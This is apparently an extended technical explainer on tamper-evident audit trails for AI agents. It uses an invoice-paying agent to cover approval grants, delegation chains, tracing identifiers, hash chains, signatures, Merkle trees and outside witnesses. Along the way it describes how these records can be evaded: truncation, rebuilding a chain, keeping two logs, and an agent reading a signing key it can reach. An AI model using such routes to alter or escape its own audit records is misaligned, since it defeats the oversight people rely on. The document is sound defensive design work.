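Zhao and colleagues' constructed example of two emails from a firm's document agent shows why the difference between a grant and a click matters so much. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant before the agent sends any external email with an attachment. The grant must name the recipient and contain the attachment's fingerprint. The agent writes its own log, the authorisation server logs grants, and a mail gateway that all external email passes through logs deliveries.

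On 4 March at 10:02:11, the authorisation server recorded that a user called Alvarez had approved grant g-5531 for one recipient and one file. The agent's entry for the email, labelled tx-19, is timed at 10:02:14 and contains the same grant, recipient and fingerprint. A second later, the gateway logged the delivery in a record that matches the other two, including the fingerprint, which the gateway computed from the attachment itself.

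The finding is strong because two of the three records come from systems that the agent's team doesn't run. But all three systems belong to the firm, so an outsider who suspected the whole firm would want a record from outside it, such as one from the recipient's mail server.

Email tx-23 went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface under Alvarez's account, but no grant. The gateway recorded the delivery, but the authorisation server's log has no grant that covers it. If the server's log is complete, the missing grant means that the email broke the policy, which disproves the firm's claim that a person approved every such email in March. By contrast, tx-19 shows only that one email followed the policy.

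Even perfect records would not show what Alvarez understood. Alvarez may have approved tx-19 without opening the attachment, and may have wanted tx-23 to go out. The records also don't settle who is legally responsible. Zhao and colleagues warn that asking people to approve every action can teach them to accept whatever the software suggests. Their policy lets one grant list several documents for the same recipient, and an auditor can still check each email against the list. For invoices, Ana might approve twelve payments at once, with every account and amount on the screen, but she would probably stop reading if there were two hundred.

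### Delegation from one agent to another

Suppose the company starts using an outside payment provider. The provider has its own agent, which chooses a payment method and deals with the bank. The bank now gets a request from an agent the company doesn't run, for a payment Ana authorised. McGuinness's draft represents this by placing one actor inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "sub_profile": "user",
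  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent-19",
    "iss": "provider.example",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "invoice-agent-7f3d",
      "iss": "company.example",
      "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
    }
  }
}
```

Ana authorised the work. The payment agent, the outer actor, is making the request, and the invoice agent, the inner actor, passed the job on. The "iss" field identifies the organisation whose naming scheme each identifier uses. A server must refuse a request if it finds the chain of actors too long, because dropping an actor would hide that actor's part in the payment.

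The inner entry is weak evidence because only the server that issued the latest token has signed the chain. The bank has to trust that server about everything that happened earlier. If the provider's server is faulty or malicious, it could list the invoice agent as the source of a payment that agent never requested. The company therefore needs its own record of what it delegated.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz describe a delegation record that shows who gave a permission, who received it, what it covers and when it expires. An auditor should also check that the delegating agent had the permission it passed on. In their sample records, an agent with permission to write to a calendar gives a second agent permission to send email, and nothing shows where the first agent got permission to send email. The samples are only illustrations, but a gap like this in a real trail would need explaining.

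Competing drafts also use the "act" field differently. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds a separate field for information about the chain of agents. In the draft's May 2026 version, a server replaces the token at each hand-over but leaves "act" as it was when the transaction began. Under McGuinness's rules, "act" would change to identify the new agent. An investigator who mixed up the two formats could blame the wrong agent, so the record should include the token's format and version.

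### Trace, span and parent identifiers

The records of one payment are spread over several logs. A program can collect them if they share a correlation identifier, which is a value attached to every record of the same task. Engineers already use such identifiers to find slow or broken steps in large systems, which is called distributed tracing.

When the harness starts work on invoice 7731, it generates a random trace identifier and includes it in every record of the task and every request to another system. Each operation within the task, such as reading an email or calling the bank, is a span with its own identifier. A span's record also contains the identifier of its parent, the span that called it. A program can use these identifiers to draw the whole task as a tree.

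W3C Trace Context, a web standard, defines how to pass the values between systems. The sender adds a "traceparent" header to its request, with a 32-character trace identifier, a 16-character identifier for the calling span, and some flags. The receiving system keeps the trace identifier and puts its own span identifier in the header of any further request it makes. The header doesn't record who acted or with what permission, so Kuehlewind and Birkholz regard the standard as a starting point that needs additions for identity, delegation and authorisation.

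OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that much monitoring software relies on, is working out common names for what agents do. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, still marked "Development", defines spans for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool. Wang (2026) reports that the project moved its AI conventions into a separate repository in June and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

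The names have also changed. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes by version. One version replaced the field for the model's provider, and another split the span for invoking an agent into two. An auditor who searches five years of records for the current name would miss records that use older names, so each record should include the version of the conventions it follows.

### Causes and retries

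A parent span shows which operation called another, but the cause of an action may be a different operation. The invoice agent finishes reading the supplier's email before it requests the payment. In the tree, these are separate branches under the same task, and nothing links the payment to the email. A causation identifier adds that link by pointing from an event to the one that directly led to it. The "parent_id" in Kuehlewind and Birkholz's sample action record works this way and points to the user's request behind the action. Such links also help order events from several machines.

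The harness can identify exactly what caused a command or a retry. When a model chooses the action, the harness can identify the input it sent to the model, but not which sentence led the model to make a payment, for example. It can therefore link the action to the latest event in the transcript and list the other documents as inputs.

Retries need a separate identifier, called an idempotency key, so that the sender can safely repeat a request after a timeout. For a bank payment, for example, the sender attaches a unique key and reuses it for every retry, and the bank stores the key with the result. If the key arrives again, the bank returns the first result without making a second payment. In the audit trail, the shared key shows that several requests were attempts at one action.

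Agents make duplicate payments harder to prevent because both the model and the harness can retry. After a timeout, the model may issue a new tool call, which the harness treats as a new payment. If the harness generates a random key for every tool call, the supplier may get paid twice. Building the key from the invoice and instalment numbers is safer.

Munoz allows the idempotency-key field of his authorisation records to hold a transaction's identifier. That works if the transaction contains a single payment. If it contained two and the software used the identifier as the key for both, the bank would treat the second payment as a repeat and not pay it.

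### One invoice through two agents and a bank

In the example below, the bank pays on the first request, but its reply gets lost. Each request carries the sender's event number so the receiver can record the cause.

| Event | Written by | Trace | Span | Parent span | Caused by | Idempotency key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The invoice agent starts on invoice 7731 | Company's harness | 7c1e | 01 | None | None | None |
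| 2. It reads the supplier's email | Company's harness | 7c1e | 02 | 01 | 1 | None |
| 3. It asks the payment agent to pay | Company's harness | 7c1e | 03 | 01 | 2 | 7731-1 |
| 4. The payment agent sends the request and gets no reply | Provider's harness | 7c1e | 04 | 03 | 3 | 7731-1 |
| 5. The bank pays 4,200 euros | Bank | b04f | 91 | None | 4 | 7731-1 |
| 6. The payment agent sends the request again | Provider's harness | 7c1e | 05 | 03 | 4 | 7731-1 |
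| 7. The bank recognises the key and returns its first answer | Bank | d29a | 92 | None | 6 | 7731-1 |

Without the last column, events 4 and 6 would look like two payments. The trace identifier changes at the bank because the W3C standard lets a system at the edge of a secure network discard the incoming trace and start a new one. An investigator who searched only for trace 7c1e would miss the payment itself, but she could find it using the idempotency key or the event number.

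An event number doesn't show whether the record it points to has been changed. After a dispute, the company could change event 3 to read 2,400 euros, and the provider's record would still point to "event 3". The harness should send the record's fingerprint with the request. The provider stores that fingerprint in its own record, where the company can't change it, so any later change to event 3 will produce a mismatch. Munoz describes a similar arrangement for work in several steps, in which each signed authorisation record includes the identifier and fingerprint of the previous one.

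Shared identifiers also give information away. Kuehlewind and Birkholz point out that a trace passed between organisations can reveal how large a task is and who took part in it earlier. They suggest that the company replace the list of earlier participants with a meaningless value before sharing the trace, and keep the key to that value itself. This hides Ana's identity from the bank, but an auditor then depends on the company to keep the key and hand it over.

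### Dropped and reused identifiers

Links between records often break by accident. An old service may not forward a header it doesn't recognise, and some software never adds the identifier that links the records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends recording a conversation identifier when the software has one "readily available", so a valid record may lack it.

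Sometimes the identifier is recorded but hard to retrieve. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a request filed with the web publishing system Drupal, describes software that records which agent run called which, but other programs can find this out only by looking for special prefixes in a list of free-form tags.

Zhao and colleagues' example includes an email, tx-31, whose entry in the agent's log has neither a grant nor a correlation identifier. The firm lost the authorisation server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The email may have had a valid grant, but no record of one survives, so the only fair finding is that nobody can tell and that the firm failed to keep its records. In the same case, the sender of a fourth email remains unknown, partly because it came from a shared account.

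Reusing an identifier can be worse, because it creates false links that look real. If the harness numbers its runs from one again after every restart, Monday's approval could appear to belong to Thursday's payment. If it reuses an idempotency key for another invoice, that invoice may go unpaid. The harness, not the model, should always generate these values, because the model might copy an old one from its transcript. Anyone who has seen a correlation identifier can also attach it to an unrelated record, so an auditor still has to compare the amount and the account.

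### Sampling

Tracing systems produce so much data that companies often keep only a sample, such as one trace in ten. The caller uses a flag in the traceparent header to show the next system whether it is keeping the trace. Sampling is reasonable for monitoring, because thirty invoices out of three hundred are enough to estimate how long a payment usually takes.

With the same setting, an audit trail would have a 90% chance of containing no record of a particular fraudulent payment. Some systems wait until a task finishes and then keep every trace that was slow or failed, but they could still discard a payment to a fraudster's account because it looks like a fast success. Tracing software may also discard data when its queue is full, which is most likely on the busiest days.

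AIMS requires durable logs of authorisation decisions. Sampling would violate that requirement, so the harness should send its event records to storage by a separate route that ignores the sampling flag. Each record can still include the trace identifier, which lets an investigator look up the technical detail if the monitoring system kept it.

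## Hash chains and signatures

The prev_hash field in the sample records contains the fingerprint of the previous record. Computing it takes a few lines of code. It is harder to ensure that two honest programs compute the same fingerprint for the same record, and to work out who could alter the trail without breaking the chain.

### Canonical encoding

A hash function works on bytes, and the same JSON data can take many forms as bytes. These two lines mean the same to any program that reads JSON:

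```json
{"amount": "4200.00", "currency": "EUR"}
{"currency":"EUR","amount":"4200.00"}
```

Two copies of a record that contain the same data will have different hashes if their spacing or field order differs. If a company loads its records into a database that reorders the fields, and an auditor exports them a year later, the auditor's check will fail and suggest tampering, although nobody has changed any data.

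Canonical encoding solves this with rules that give each piece of data exactly one form as bytes. Every program converts a record to that form before hashing it. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, RFC 8785) sets out such rules for JSON. A program removes the spaces between elements, sorts the fields by name at every level, and leaves lists in their original order. It writes numbers and special characters the way JavaScript does, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 1E30 becomes 1e+30. RFC 8785 is informational, not an official internet standard, but Sharif's draft requires it and forbids alternatives.

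The rules leave text unchanged, which can cause false alarms. Unicode, the common system for encoding text, allows "é" to be stored as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The supplier name "Café Example" could therefore have two different fingerprints while looking the same on screen.

Long numbers can cause the opposite problem, an undetected edit. Many programs read JSON numbers with only about 16 digits of precision, so they turn 9007199254740993 into 9007199254740992. Someone could change the last digit of a long transaction number in the file without changing the fingerprint. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text.

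CBOR is a binary format for the same kinds of data as JSON, and Bindschaedler and colleagues use it in their prototype. It also allows several encodings of the same data. *CBOR Common Deterministic Encoding (CDE)* (Bormann, 2025) allows only one by requiring the shortest form of each value, lengths stated in advance and sorted field names. The whole number 1 and the decimal 1.0 still produce different bytes, so programs have to agree on which type to use for an amount. Bormann's draft expired in April 2026, and *dCBOR* (McNally, Allen and colleagues, 2026) is a separate draft on the same subject. A trail in CBOR should therefore record which encoding rules and version it follows.

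A company can avoid most of this by keeping the exact bytes that the harness hashed and giving those to the auditor. Reformatting the file changes those bytes, so a trail that will pass through several databases is safer with a canonical form.

### Three invoices in a chain

The rule for the chain is short. For every record *i* after the first:

```
prev_hash(i) = SHA-256(canonical(record(i-1)))
```

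SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces fingerprints usually written as 64 characters. The three payments below, all from one morning, have made-up fingerprints of four characters. The auditor's program computes the last column, which isn't in the file.

| Record | Content | prev_hash | Computed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay 900 euros, invoice 7730 | null | a91c |
| 2 | Pay 4,200 euros, invoice 7731 | a91c | 5e07 |
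| 3 | Pay 310 euros, invoice 7732 | 5e07 | d2f8 |

Each fingerprint covers the whole record, including its prev_hash, so d2f8 depends on all three payments. In a longer chain, the last fingerprint would depend on every payment.

If someone changes the amount in record 2 from 4,200 to 2,400, the record's fingerprint becomes 83bb. Record 3 still contains 5e07, so the check fails between records 2 and 3. The mismatch doesn't show which of the two records was changed, since altering the prev_hash in record 3 would have the same effect. Deleting record 2 also fails the check, because record 3 then follows record 1, whose fingerprint is a91c, not 5e07.

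If someone deletes record 3, the program still confirms that record 2 contains a91c, reaches the end of the file and reports an intact chain. Cutting off the end of a log like this is called truncation. The program would also miss a change from 310 to 3,100 euros in record 3, because no later record contains that record's fingerprint.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tried edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. With the chain alone, their program caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those at the final event. A chain catches every simple edit before the last record but none at the last record. An attacker can choose which record to change, and the newest is often the one worth hiding, so these results don't mean that a chain has a 90% chance of catching a fraud.

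Someone who controls the whole file can hide a change by recomputing the fingerprints that follow it. After changing record 2 to 2,400 euros, they write its new fingerprint, 83bb, into record 3, whose own fingerprint becomes, say, 17ce. Every link now matches, so only an outside copy of the original fingerprint d2f8 would reveal the change. Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype takes about 48 microseconds to write an event, and at that speed an attacker could rebuild a chain of a million records in under a minute. Kodathala, whose gateway keeps a hash chain of its decisions, acknowledges that a privileged user could rewrite all of it.

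A bare chain is therefore useful against accidents and against people who can edit only some of the records. It offers little protection against the company that runs the agent.

### Signatures and who holds the key

Signing each record makes it harder for someone who alters one to rebuild the chain. In Sharif's procedure, the software assembles the record, including its prev_hash, converts it to canonical form, hashes it, signs the result with a private key and adds the signature to the record. The next record's prev_hash covers the signed record. An auditor's program therefore has to leave the signature out of the record when verifying the signature, but include it when checking the chain. A program that gets this wrong will report tampering in an unaltered trail.

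Someone who changes record 2 can still write 83bb into record 3, but can't produce a valid signature for either record without the private key. The signatures therefore stop a database administrator or a storage company from rewriting the trail, unless they hold the key. They don't prevent the deletion of record 3, because the signatures on records 1 and 2 remain valid.

Some systems instead use a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed with a secret key that the writer and the checker share. MACs are much faster than signatures, but anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. If the supplier and the company both had the key, neither could prove to a court which of them had written a record. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter make this objection to shared-key logs for uses like public financial auditing, though they add that signatures require a lot of computation from both the writer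 and the checker.

The private key should be out of the agent's reach. An agent that can run commands on the harness's machine may be able to read the key file and sign anything. Sharif recommends that an independent recorder use a separate key from the agent's. But the draft's signing steps refer to the agent's private key, so a developer who followed them literally would lose the benefit of a separate key.

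Moving the key to another machine isn't enough if the signing service there signs everything it receives. An intruder in the harness could submit an altered record 2 and get back a valid signature. The service should store the last sequence number and fingerprint it signed for each run, and refuse to sign a different record with a number it has already used. The intruder could then add false records at the end but couldn't replace old ones, though whoever administers the signing service could still do both.

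### Sequence numbers and closing records

The chain alone shows that something is missing between two records, and sequence numbers also show how many records are missing. Kodathala's checking program reports a gap in the numbers, a wrong link and an altered record as separate faults, so an investigator knows where to start.

Event numbers can also reveal truncation if someone else has seen them. If the bank received a request marked as event 412, and the company hands over a trail that ends at event 409, events are missing from the end.

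A closing record is the last record of a run and contains the total number of records. Once the harness has signed a closing record with a count of 413, nobody without the key can pass off a shorter version as the finished run. Someone without the key can delete the closing record too, but then the run looks unfinished, which should prompt questions.

A crash also leaves a run without a closing record. Sharif's draft recommends closing records but doesn't require them, and calls a run without one "orphaned". Monitoring software should then write a substitute. An intruder could exploit this by deleting the last twenty records, crashing the harness and waiting for the monitor to close the run as if nothing were missing. The substitute should therefore include the highest sequence number the monitor itself saw. Investigators should treat any orphaned run as possibly truncated.

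### Keys that change with every record

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, showed how to protect existing log entries if an intruder later takes over the logging machine and gets the key. Their method changes the key after every entry and destroys the old one.

An earlier version by Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret starting key, A(1). The original method also encrypts the entries, but without that part the calculation for entry *i* is:

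```
chain(i) = hash(chain(i-1), entry(i))
tag(i)   = MAC(A(i), chain(i))
A(i+1)   = hash(A(i))
```

The logging machine stores the entry, the chain value and the tag, then permanently overwrites A(i) with A(i+1). An intruder who arrives after entry 412 finds A(413) in memory. Nobody knows a practical way to run a hash function backwards, so the intruder can't recover A(412) or compute a valid tag for an altered entry 412. The trusted machine still has A(1), so it can calculate every later key and check every tag.

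To close the log, the machine writes a final entry and destroys the last key. An intruder who later cuts off the end can't write a new closing entry at an earlier point, because the key for that position no longer exists. The trusted machine also receives a notice when each log starts, so it would detect the loss of an entire file.

The protection ends at the break-in, because the intruder then has the current key and can log anything. Even the latest entry is exposed to tampering if the intruder gets in before the machine has overwritten that entry's key.

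The trusted machine can also forge entries, because it knows the starting key. If the company owns that machine, the method protects the company from intruders but not the supplier from the company. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) addresses this by using public-key cryptography to separate creating a log from verifying it.

Schneier and Kelsey point out that none of this is necessary if the logging machine always has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine, because it can send each entry there. The invoice agent needs a network connection to pay anyone, so it should send records away immediately by default. Changing keys can then protect the records still waiting to be sent.

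In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) present Nitro, a Linux logging system that applies this idea to attacks lasting fractions of a second. They assume that an intruder's first steps appear in the log before the intruder gains full control of the machine. Many loggers queue records for later processing, and earlier researchers showed that an intruder can alter the records before they are processed. Nitro computes the MAC in the operating system's kernel as soon as each event occurs, then replaces the key.

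Nitro combines the MACs into a running tag for each processor core and occasionally saves an encrypted copy of the tag in the log. An older system, KennyLoggings, stored a readable tag next to every record, so an intruder could delete the newest records and present an old tag as the current one. Nitro's encryption prevents this attack. If tampering does occur, an auditor can find the last saved tag that still matches and trust the records before it.

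### Storage that refuses changes

Schneier and Kelsey state that cryptography can't prevent someone from deleting a log. Preventing deletion requires hardware that can't erase, such as write-once discs or paper. They mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

Companies now more often use an object lock, a cloud storage setting that prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file until a set date. They can also give the harness a database account that can add rows but not edit or remove them. Someone can get around either safeguard.

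| Storage | Who can still change or remove a record |
|---|---|
| Write-once disc or paper printout | Anyone who can physically destroy or swap it |
| Object lock with an override | An administrator who has the override permission |
| Strict object lock | The storage provider; on Amazon's service, also anyone who can close the whole account |
| Append-only database account | A database administrator, or anyone who can edit the database's files directly |

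Locked storage and signed chains make up for each other's weaknesses. Locked storage preserves the original figure of 4,200 euros, which a chain can't do. A copy of the file contains no evidence that the lock was on all year, but it does include the signatures and links, which the supplier can check itself.

A lock also doesn't protect a record that hasn't reached the storage yet. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues suggest signing each record immediately and moving it within a fixed time to storage that can't be rewritten. Most records from before a break-in would then survive, and the auditor could tell which were genuine.

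The combination adds little if one person can override the lock and also use the signing key. Sharif suggests keeping two copies of the trail, one in a searchable database that the agent's operator runs and one in append-only storage that someone else controls, such as an outside auditor. The separate control matters more than the type of storage. Software compares the two copies every hour or every day.

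Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. That seems right when a company is checking its own agent and wants to know the truth. In a dispute with a supplier, the company might want to alter the record, and it controls both the chain and the storage.

### What it costs in speed

Speed is hardly a concern for an agent's own event records. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full prototype took a median of 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain JSON logging. They describe the 48 microseconds as added time, but their measurements show that it is the total, so the prototype adds about 28. This doesn't include signing every record. Sharif estimates 2 milliseconds per record with signing, without explaining in the draft how this was measured. That is still short compared with the 890 milliseconds taken by the payment in the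 draft's example, and signing 10,000 records a day would take 20 seconds.

Operating-system logging is much more demanding. A program makes a system call whenever it opens a file or connects to a network, and a busy machine makes huge numbers of them. A log of these calls is valuable because it can show actions an agent took without going through the harness.

When such a logger can't keep up, it drops records. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues measured the losses in seven tests designed to overload the machine, repeating each test 30 times.

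| System | Cryptographic protection | Share of records lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31–98% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | Yes | 10–52% |
| eAudit | No | 0–5% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2% |

The researchers ran the competing systems themselves, and their tests were heavier than ordinary workloads, but the differences are large and the systems' designs explain them. QuickLog2 builds on Linux's standard audit program, which discards records under heavy load. eAudit is fast on its own, but it lost far more records once the researchers added cryptography, which its design hadn't allowed for. Nitro gives each processor core its own key, so the cores don't have to wait for each other. It also shrinks the records, which averaged 24 bytes in one test, compared with 850 for the standard Linux program.

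A hash chain covers only the records that reach it. If a logger drops half of the events before signing them, the other half will still pass every check, so the harness should count the records it drops and write that number into the trail.

A variant called Nitro-R saves more time by discarding repeated events before signing. In the tests, it treated two events as duplicates if the same process made the same call with the same arguments within one second. That may be fine for a program that reads one file repeatedly, but in a payment trail, two identical events less than a second apart could be the double payment an investigator is looking for. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues recommend the ordinary version of Nitro for financial platforms.

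## Merkle trees, witnesses and timestamps

The company that runs the invoice agent holds the signing key, the hash chain and the storage, so it can rewrite the whole log. It can also keep two logs, each of which passes every check on its own. It could then show the supplier a log in which the money went to the right account, and the insurer one in which it went to a fraudster.

Outsiders can detect both tricks if they hold checkpoints, which are signed statements of how many records the log contains and the fingerprint that commits to them all. Suppose an outside auditor received a checkpoint for 413 records at noon. If the company later rewrites record 412, the records it hands over will no longer produce the auditor's fingerprint. The supplier and the insurer can discover the two logs when they compare checkpoints and find the same record count with different fingerprints. Both checkpoints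 carry the company's signature, so the company issued both unless someone stole its key.

Someone has to compare the checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the log's operator is completely untrustworthy. They point out that an operator who knows nobody will ever check a particular checkpoint can tamper freely with the records it covers. Their design needs at least one honest auditor and a way for auditors to exchange checkpoints.

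The checkpoint could hold the last fingerprint of a hash chain, but to check record 2 against a checkpoint at record 413, the supplier would need every record in between, including payments to its competitors. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving the presence of one randomly chosen event takes about 800 megabytes with a chain and about 3 kilobytes with their tree.

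### A tree over eight records

A Merkle tree combines fingerprints in pairs until only one is left. For eight records, a program computes a fingerprint of each, h1 to h8. It then hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and does the same with the other pairs. It hashes the four results in pairs to get two, then hashes those two together to get the root, which goes into the checkpoint.

```
                      root
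               /                \
          h1234                  h5678
         /     \                /     \
      h12       h34          h56       h78
     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Say record 3 is the payment to the supplier, who already has the record and a checkpoint with the root. The company sends three more fingerprints, h4, h12 and h5678, and the supplier calculates:

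```
h3    = hash(record 3)
h34   = hash(h3, h4)
h1234 = hash(h12, h34)
root  = hash(h1234, h5678)
```

If the result matches the root in the checkpoint, record 3 was in the log when the company made that checkpoint. If the company had changed the amount, h3 and every later line would be different. Nobody knows a practical way to choose three other fingerprints that would lead back to the same root. The supplier sees no other payments, only the fingerprints of record 4 and two larger groups.

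Each time the log doubles, the proof grows by one fingerprint. A proof for *n* records contains at most log₂ *n* fingerprints, rounded up, which is 3 for eight records, 10 for a thousand, 20 for a million and 27 for 80 million. A SHA-256 fingerprint is 32 bytes, so a proof for a million records is 640 bytes, which is smaller than the sample payment record.

### Proving that a log has only grown

The supplier's calculation is an inclusion proof. An auditor who receives regular checkpoints also wants a consistency proof, which shows that the newer log contains everything in the older one, unchanged and in the same order.

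Suppose the auditor has a checkpoint from when the log had four records, with root h1234. When the log reaches eight records, the company sends h5678, and the auditor hashes the two together. If the result matches the new root, the first four records haven't changed. If the checkpoint had covered six records instead, the company would send h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor would rebuild the old root from h1234 and h56, and the new one from all three. A consistency proof for a log of a million records contains at most 21 fingerprints.

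Both kinds of proof are part of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. A bank can watch the logs and notice if someone has issued a certificate for its website to an impostor. But *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) acknowledges that a dishonest log can get around the auditing by showing different versions of itself to different people. A consistency proof connects two checkpoints that the auditor already has, so it can't reveal a checkpoint that the company sent only to the insurer.

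Crosby and Wallach also use the tree for searches. Each node can store the largest payment beneath it, and the hashes cover that figure too. If an auditor asks for all payments above 4,000 euros, the company can return them with a proof that the omitted parts of the tree contain no others. The company has to choose which figures to store when it creates the log, and the proof covers only payments in the log.

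### Leaf encoding and odd numbers of records

If a Merkle tree hashes records and pairs of fingerprints in the same way, a false proof can look valid. In the tree above, h34 is the hash of h3 followed by h4, which together are 64 bytes. A dishonest company could present those 64 bytes as a record and "prove" with two fingerprints that it was in the log. The record would be gibberish, but a program that checked only the proof would accept it. Certificate Transparency prevents this by putting a byte in front of the data before hashing it, 00 for a record and 01 for a pair of fingerprints, so the same data can't pass as both.

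When a log has an odd number of records, some programs pair the last fingerprint with a copy of itself. A log of A, B and C then has the same root as a log of A, B, C and C. If C is a payment, the root doesn't show whether the company paid once or twice. *PALA-1*, a draft audit format for AI systems and robots (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026), links this mistake to a software vulnerability catalogued in 2012. Like Certificate Transparency, the format moves the unpaired fingerprint up a level unchanged.

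The Agent Flight Recorder, a prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues, copies the last fingerprint whenever the number of records isn't a power of two. A batch with its last record repeated can therefore have the same Merkle root as the original. This affected every full batch in the main tests, which used batches of 100. The prototype also numbers its events, so a reader with the whole batch would notice a repeat. Including the number of records in the checkpoint would let other readers rule one out.

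### Who can hold the checkpoints

An anchor is an outside party or system that fixes a checkpoint in this way. The simplest anchor is an auditor who receives each checkpoint by email, asks for a consistency proof and keeps the latest checkpoint. This costs almost nothing beyond the auditor's fee. The supplier has to trust the auditor not to collude with the company, and if the insurer uses a different auditor, the two auditors have to compare the checkpoints they received.

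A witness is a party outside the company's control that does the same job automatically. Under the specification *tlog witness*, the log's software sends the witness each new checkpoint with a consistency proof. The witness uses the proof to check the new checkpoint against the last one it saw from that log and, if they are consistent, returns a timestamped signature. It stores one checkpoint per log and never needs the records. Its first signature for a log means little, because it has no earlier checkpoint to compare.

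One witness can confirm only that it hasn't seen a second version. A related specification, *tlog cosignature*, therefore has readers look for signatures from several witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof. If readers require signatures from three of five witnesses, the company needs six signatures to get two different logs accepted, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness refuses to do. If two signatures were enough, the company could show one log to two witnesses and a different log to two others, and both logs would be accepted even if all four witnesses were honest.

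A timestamp authority signs a log's fingerprint together with the current time, usually in the format set by the internet standard RFC 3161. The company then can't write a log in December and claim it dates from November. But the authority doesn't compare one fingerprint with the next, so a company could get timestamps for two logs every hour and decide later which to show.

Two recent systems for agents use such timestamps. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) seals each complete run with a signature, a timestamp and an entry in a Merkle tree log. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also read the documentation of eleven popular agent-tracing tools in June 2026 and found that none made its stored traces tamper-evident. *Mandato* (2026) timestamps the roots of batches and aims to use "qualified" authorities, whose timestamps EU law presumes to be intact. Anyone disputing a checkpoint in court would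 then have to show that something was wrong with it.

A transparency service keeps a public or shared log for many organisations. The IETF has published a standard design for these services called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes a version in which the company signs a statement and submits it to the service. The service checks the signature and checks the statement against its own published rules, then adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. The receipt is a signed inclusion proof, which the supplier can check without contacting the service. The company can submit a fingerprint instead of the record itself, and it can register the same statement with several services in case one is dishonest.

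SCITT was designed to track software components, and *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts it to agents. Every payment gets its own signed record, which must reach an independent custodian within five minutes. The custodian must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour, but it could still collude with the company to invent or delete evidence. The draft, which expired in October 2026, uses a hash chain. The custodian's receipt confirms a single payment, but connecting that payment to a later checkpoint takes the hashes of every record in between. The draft is therefore only partly right to describe the chain as equivalent to a Merkle tree for proving inclusion.

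A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers copy and check, so no single company can change an old entry unnoticed. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish one 32-byte fingerprint per batch of events, with a link to the previous batch. As with any timestamp, the entry's date shows only the latest time the records could have been written. Brömme warns that when several agents publish entries at once, fees and network delays can affect the order in which they appear.

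| Anchor | Whom the supplier must trust | Usual delay | Cost | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor holding checkpoints | The auditor | As agreed, often an hour or a day | The auditor's fee | Only the auditor sees the number of records |
| Cosigning witnesses | Enough of the witnesses | Seconds | Very low | Number of records and how fast it grows |
| RFC 3161 timestamp authority | The authority's clock and key | Seconds | Low | A fingerprint and the time of the request |
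| SCITT transparency service | The service's operator, unless others check its log | Seconds to minutes | Low | Who submitted what kind of statement, and when |
| Public blockchain | The network as a whole | Seconds to minutes | From a fraction of a cent to several dollars per checkpoint | Everyone can see each fingerprint and its time, permanently |

None of these anchors requires the contents of a payment record, but Emirdag notes that an observer could still work out from the timing how busy an agent is and when.

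### Records since the last checkpoint

An anchor protects only the records that the latest checkpoint covers. Suppose the company makes a checkpoint every 100 records, and the latest one ended at record 400. The payment is record 412 and Ana's pause is record 413. Until the checkpoint at record 500, someone with the signing key can rewrite records 401 to 413. They could change the account number or move the pause ahead of the payment, and no anchor would reveal the change.

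How long records stay exposed depends on how busy the agent is. At one record per second, a batch of 100 takes 100 seconds. At 100 records an hour, some records stay exposed for an hour. If the agent stops for the weekend at record 413, records 401 to 413 stay exposed until Monday. The company should also set a time limit, such as a checkpoint every 100 records or every minute, whichever comes first.

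The company might also delay a checkpoint to gain time to rewrite the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that someone outside the company monitor whether checkpoints arrive regularly. Brömme recommends anchoring high-impact events immediately and leaving routine ones for the next batch.

A fingerprint in the payment's reference text also works as a checkpoint. Because the records are chained, the fingerprint of record 411 covers everything up to and including the approval, so the company can't alter any of those records without contradicting the bank's copy. The outcome and Ana's pause come afterward, so they still need a later checkpoint.

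### Tests of the Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much overhead each layer of protection adds and what tampering it detects. They started with a plain JSON log, then added structured records, a hash chain, a Merkle tree for every 100 events, and finally a blockchain entry for every tree. The workloads were artificial runs of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tool calls, such as file edits, database queries and approvals. About 15% of the calls ran at the same time as others. They repeated the speed tests 30 times on one Apple computer. For tampering, they tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log, reordered records, and second versions of the log.

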